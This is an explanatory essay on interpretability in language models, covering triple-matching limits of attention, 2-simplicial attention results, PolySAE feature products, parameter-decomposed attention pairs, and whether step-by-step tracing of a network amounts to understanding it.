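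A network or a person can check one triple in two easy steps, by adding two of the numbers and then adding the third. Searching for a triple is difficult because a list of 1,000 numbers has about half a million sums of two, and a layer has only 1,000 positions to store them in. A parity, by contrast, splits well into small steps because each step passes on a single bit.

Sanford and colleagues doubt that language requires much pure triple matching. For example, a transformer could identify a sentence's subject, verb and object by matching words in pairs and using clues stored with each word. If they are right, the limit rarely matters for text.

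### Attention over triples

One way to find out is to build a network that compares three positions at once and see whether it predicts text better. Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Simplex*, did this with 2-simplicial attention, a design from 2019. Each position has a second key k′ and a second value, and the score links one query to two keys:

score(i,j,k) = Σ qᵢ(l) · kⱼ(l) · k′ₖ(l) / √d, summed over the d entries

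Softmax then runs over all pairs of positions j and k. Roy and colleagues prove that a close relative of this score solves the triple task with one head and lists of only seven numbers. (They also describe Sanford and colleagues as having shown that ordinary attention needs exponentially many layers for the task. That overstates the 2023 paper, which leaves the case of many layers as a conjecture and expects growth as a power of N.)

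A text of n words has about n³ triples, so the full version is too expensive for long texts. Roy and colleagues let each query see 512 positions through one key and 32 through the other, or 16,384 pairs. They used this kind of attention in every fourth layer and compared the models with ordinary transformers of similar size, trained on the same number of tokens. The table shows the change in error, measured by how improbable a model finds the correct answers, so negative numbers are improvements:

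| Active parameters | School math (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.8% | +0.2% | 0.0% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | −1.5% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −1.0% |
| 3.5 billion | −2.3% | −1.1% | −2.2% | −0.5% |

The smallest model gained nothing from triple attention, and the larger ones gained 1 or 2 percent. Roy and colleagues fitted a curve to the three sizes and estimated that error falls faster with size under triple attention, with an exponent 7 to 20 percent higher. Three points are very few for such an estimate. The curve is steeper partly because the smallest model started slightly behind, and on two of the four benchmarks the gain was smaller at 3.5 billion parameters than at 2 billion.

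Das, Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention*, reduced the computation the method needs, so that both keys can range over all the previous text. They noticed that the triple score can be written as an ordinary score. Multiplying the query by the second key, entry by entry, gives a composite query, and its dot product with the first key is the triple score. The arity therefore falls from three to two if the query and the second key count as one unit. Their model's error on new text fell from 2.35 to 2.32. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty) fell from 40 to 38.

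The gains may be small because pairwise comparisons over several layers are already enough for most of what ordinary text requires, or because triples are useful but hard to learn. These experiments can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Products of learned features

Engineers chose positions and numbers as units, but researchers can instead look for units that the network seems to have learned. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activity at one position as a weighted sum of a few learned features, such as one that responds to words about stars. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds terms for the products of two and three features. The autoencoders it compares use 64 active features out of 16,384.

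The main example in the PolySAE paper is the word "Starbucks". An ordinary sparse autoencoder can give the word its own feature, which makes the order one. PolySAE combines a "star" feature with a "coffee" feature, and their product adds something that neither contributes alone, so the order is two. The language model is the same in both cases, and only the features used to describe it differ. In a third-order example, features for the ending "-ing", the stock market and investment combine at the name "Investing.com".

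Koromilas and colleagues tested four language models with up to about 2 billion parameters and three kinds of autoencoder. For tasks such as recognizing a text's language or topic, they picked the single most informative feature and measured how well it classified new examples on a scale from 0 to 100. PolySAE's features scored about 8 points higher on average. The gain averaged 11.7 points for the small GPT-2 and 3.3 for Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. The paper reports a combined gain for second-order and third-order terms, so readers can't tell how much the triples add to the pairs.

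Including products of features did not generally make the description more accurate, as it should have if those products were a large part of the models' activity. PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher than an ordinary autoencoder's in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and the same in two. An ordinary autoencoder is a special case of PolySAE with the product terms set to zero, so the extra terms evidently explained little activity that single features could not. They may still have led to better features.

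Koromilas and colleagues also tried to steer the small GPT-2 toward combined concepts. When they added the directions for "Canada" and "oil" to the model's activity, it completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". The intended word moved up the model's ranking in 71 percent of 324 combinations of prompt and concept. But they added only the two directions, not the product term, so the test supports the individual features more than their interaction.

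Many of the learned interactions may have no clear meaning. Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate 70,000 pairs of features on how well the contexts matched the concept the pair implied, and 12 percent of the pairs scored above 0.9.

### One pair of parts across several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the parameters of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each resulting part reads one pattern of activity and writes another. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it splits exactly into a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query part and a key part. The attention layer they studied most closely used 15 query parts and 48 key parts, which makes 720 possible pairs.

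One pair of parts accounts for much of the layer's attention to the immediately preceding words. Both parts are active on more than 96 percent of tokens, and together they raise the attention score at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, attention to recent words fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query part made no visible difference. Nearly all the heads in the layer contribute to this behavior at least weakly, so a circuit made of heads would have to include most of them to capture what this one pair does.

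Another pair detects phrases such as "it is" and "it seems". The query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and the key part responds to "it". The query part is active on most such verbs but usually affects the output only when a suitable word came before, so the interaction is of order two. The detection is crude, because the verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

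The strength of a pair can also depend on the distance between the two words. A reader then has to relate a query part, a key part, a distance and the resulting score, which is within the four-variable limit.

The steps after the comparison are less tidy. For a key part that responds mainly to punctuation, Bushnaq and colleagues list 17 closely associated value parts and others with weaker links. They also did a preliminary check of how often parts in the MLP blocks act on the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs overlapped little, but a few parts overlapped with almost all the others, and one layer had many strong overlaps. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude, and it doesn't show how much the overlaps affect the output. Because it compares parts in pairs, it also can't reveal a neuron that responds only when five parts are active together.

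### Following every step

If somebody eventually splits a large model into steps that each relate at most four things, a person could check any one step. But there might be millions of steps, and people might have no words for many of the intermediate results, so it isn't obvious that being able to check each step would count as understanding the model.

There is a good case that people could understand a long chain of steps. Mathematicians accept proofs too long for anyone to hold in mind all at once, because they can check each line. Someone with a complete list of a network's steps could trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it and work out what would happen if that step were different. In a small example of this kind of control, Bushnaq and colleagues used what they knew about their model's parts to edit by hand how it predicts emotions. A long chain may also get shorter with study,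 since people can learn a group of steps as one unit, as they do with velocity, which combines distance and time.

The main objection is that the standard is too easy to meet. Any function of bits can be split into two-input steps, even a table of random outputs, which has nothing to understand. If being able to follow each step were enough, people would already understand every program that runs on a computer. Following the steps is also unreliable. A person who gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake.

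This gets worse when the intermediate results have no familiar meaning. A chip that multiplies two 32-bit numbers contains thousands of two-input gates. Engineers can understand it because they know that certain groups of gates add two digits and pass on a carry. Someone who had the wiring diagram but didn't know what a carry is could work out the correct output for any inputs, gate by gate, and still not notice that the chip multiplies.

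The ten-bit parity suggests a more demanding test, which is whether a person can predict the effect of a change without recalculating. Someone who has only the list of nine XOR steps can work out the answer for any row of bits, but someone who knows that the steps check for an odd number of 1s can also predict that flipping two bits will leave the answer unchanged. Predicting changes this way is a reasonable sign of understanding, and researchers can test for it. The pair of parts that looks at recent words does well by this standard, because a reader can predict from its description which kind of attention will fall, and in which heads, if somebody removes the pair. For a chain of a thousand steps, a reader could make such predictions only if the intermediate results had descriptions much shorter than the steps behind them.
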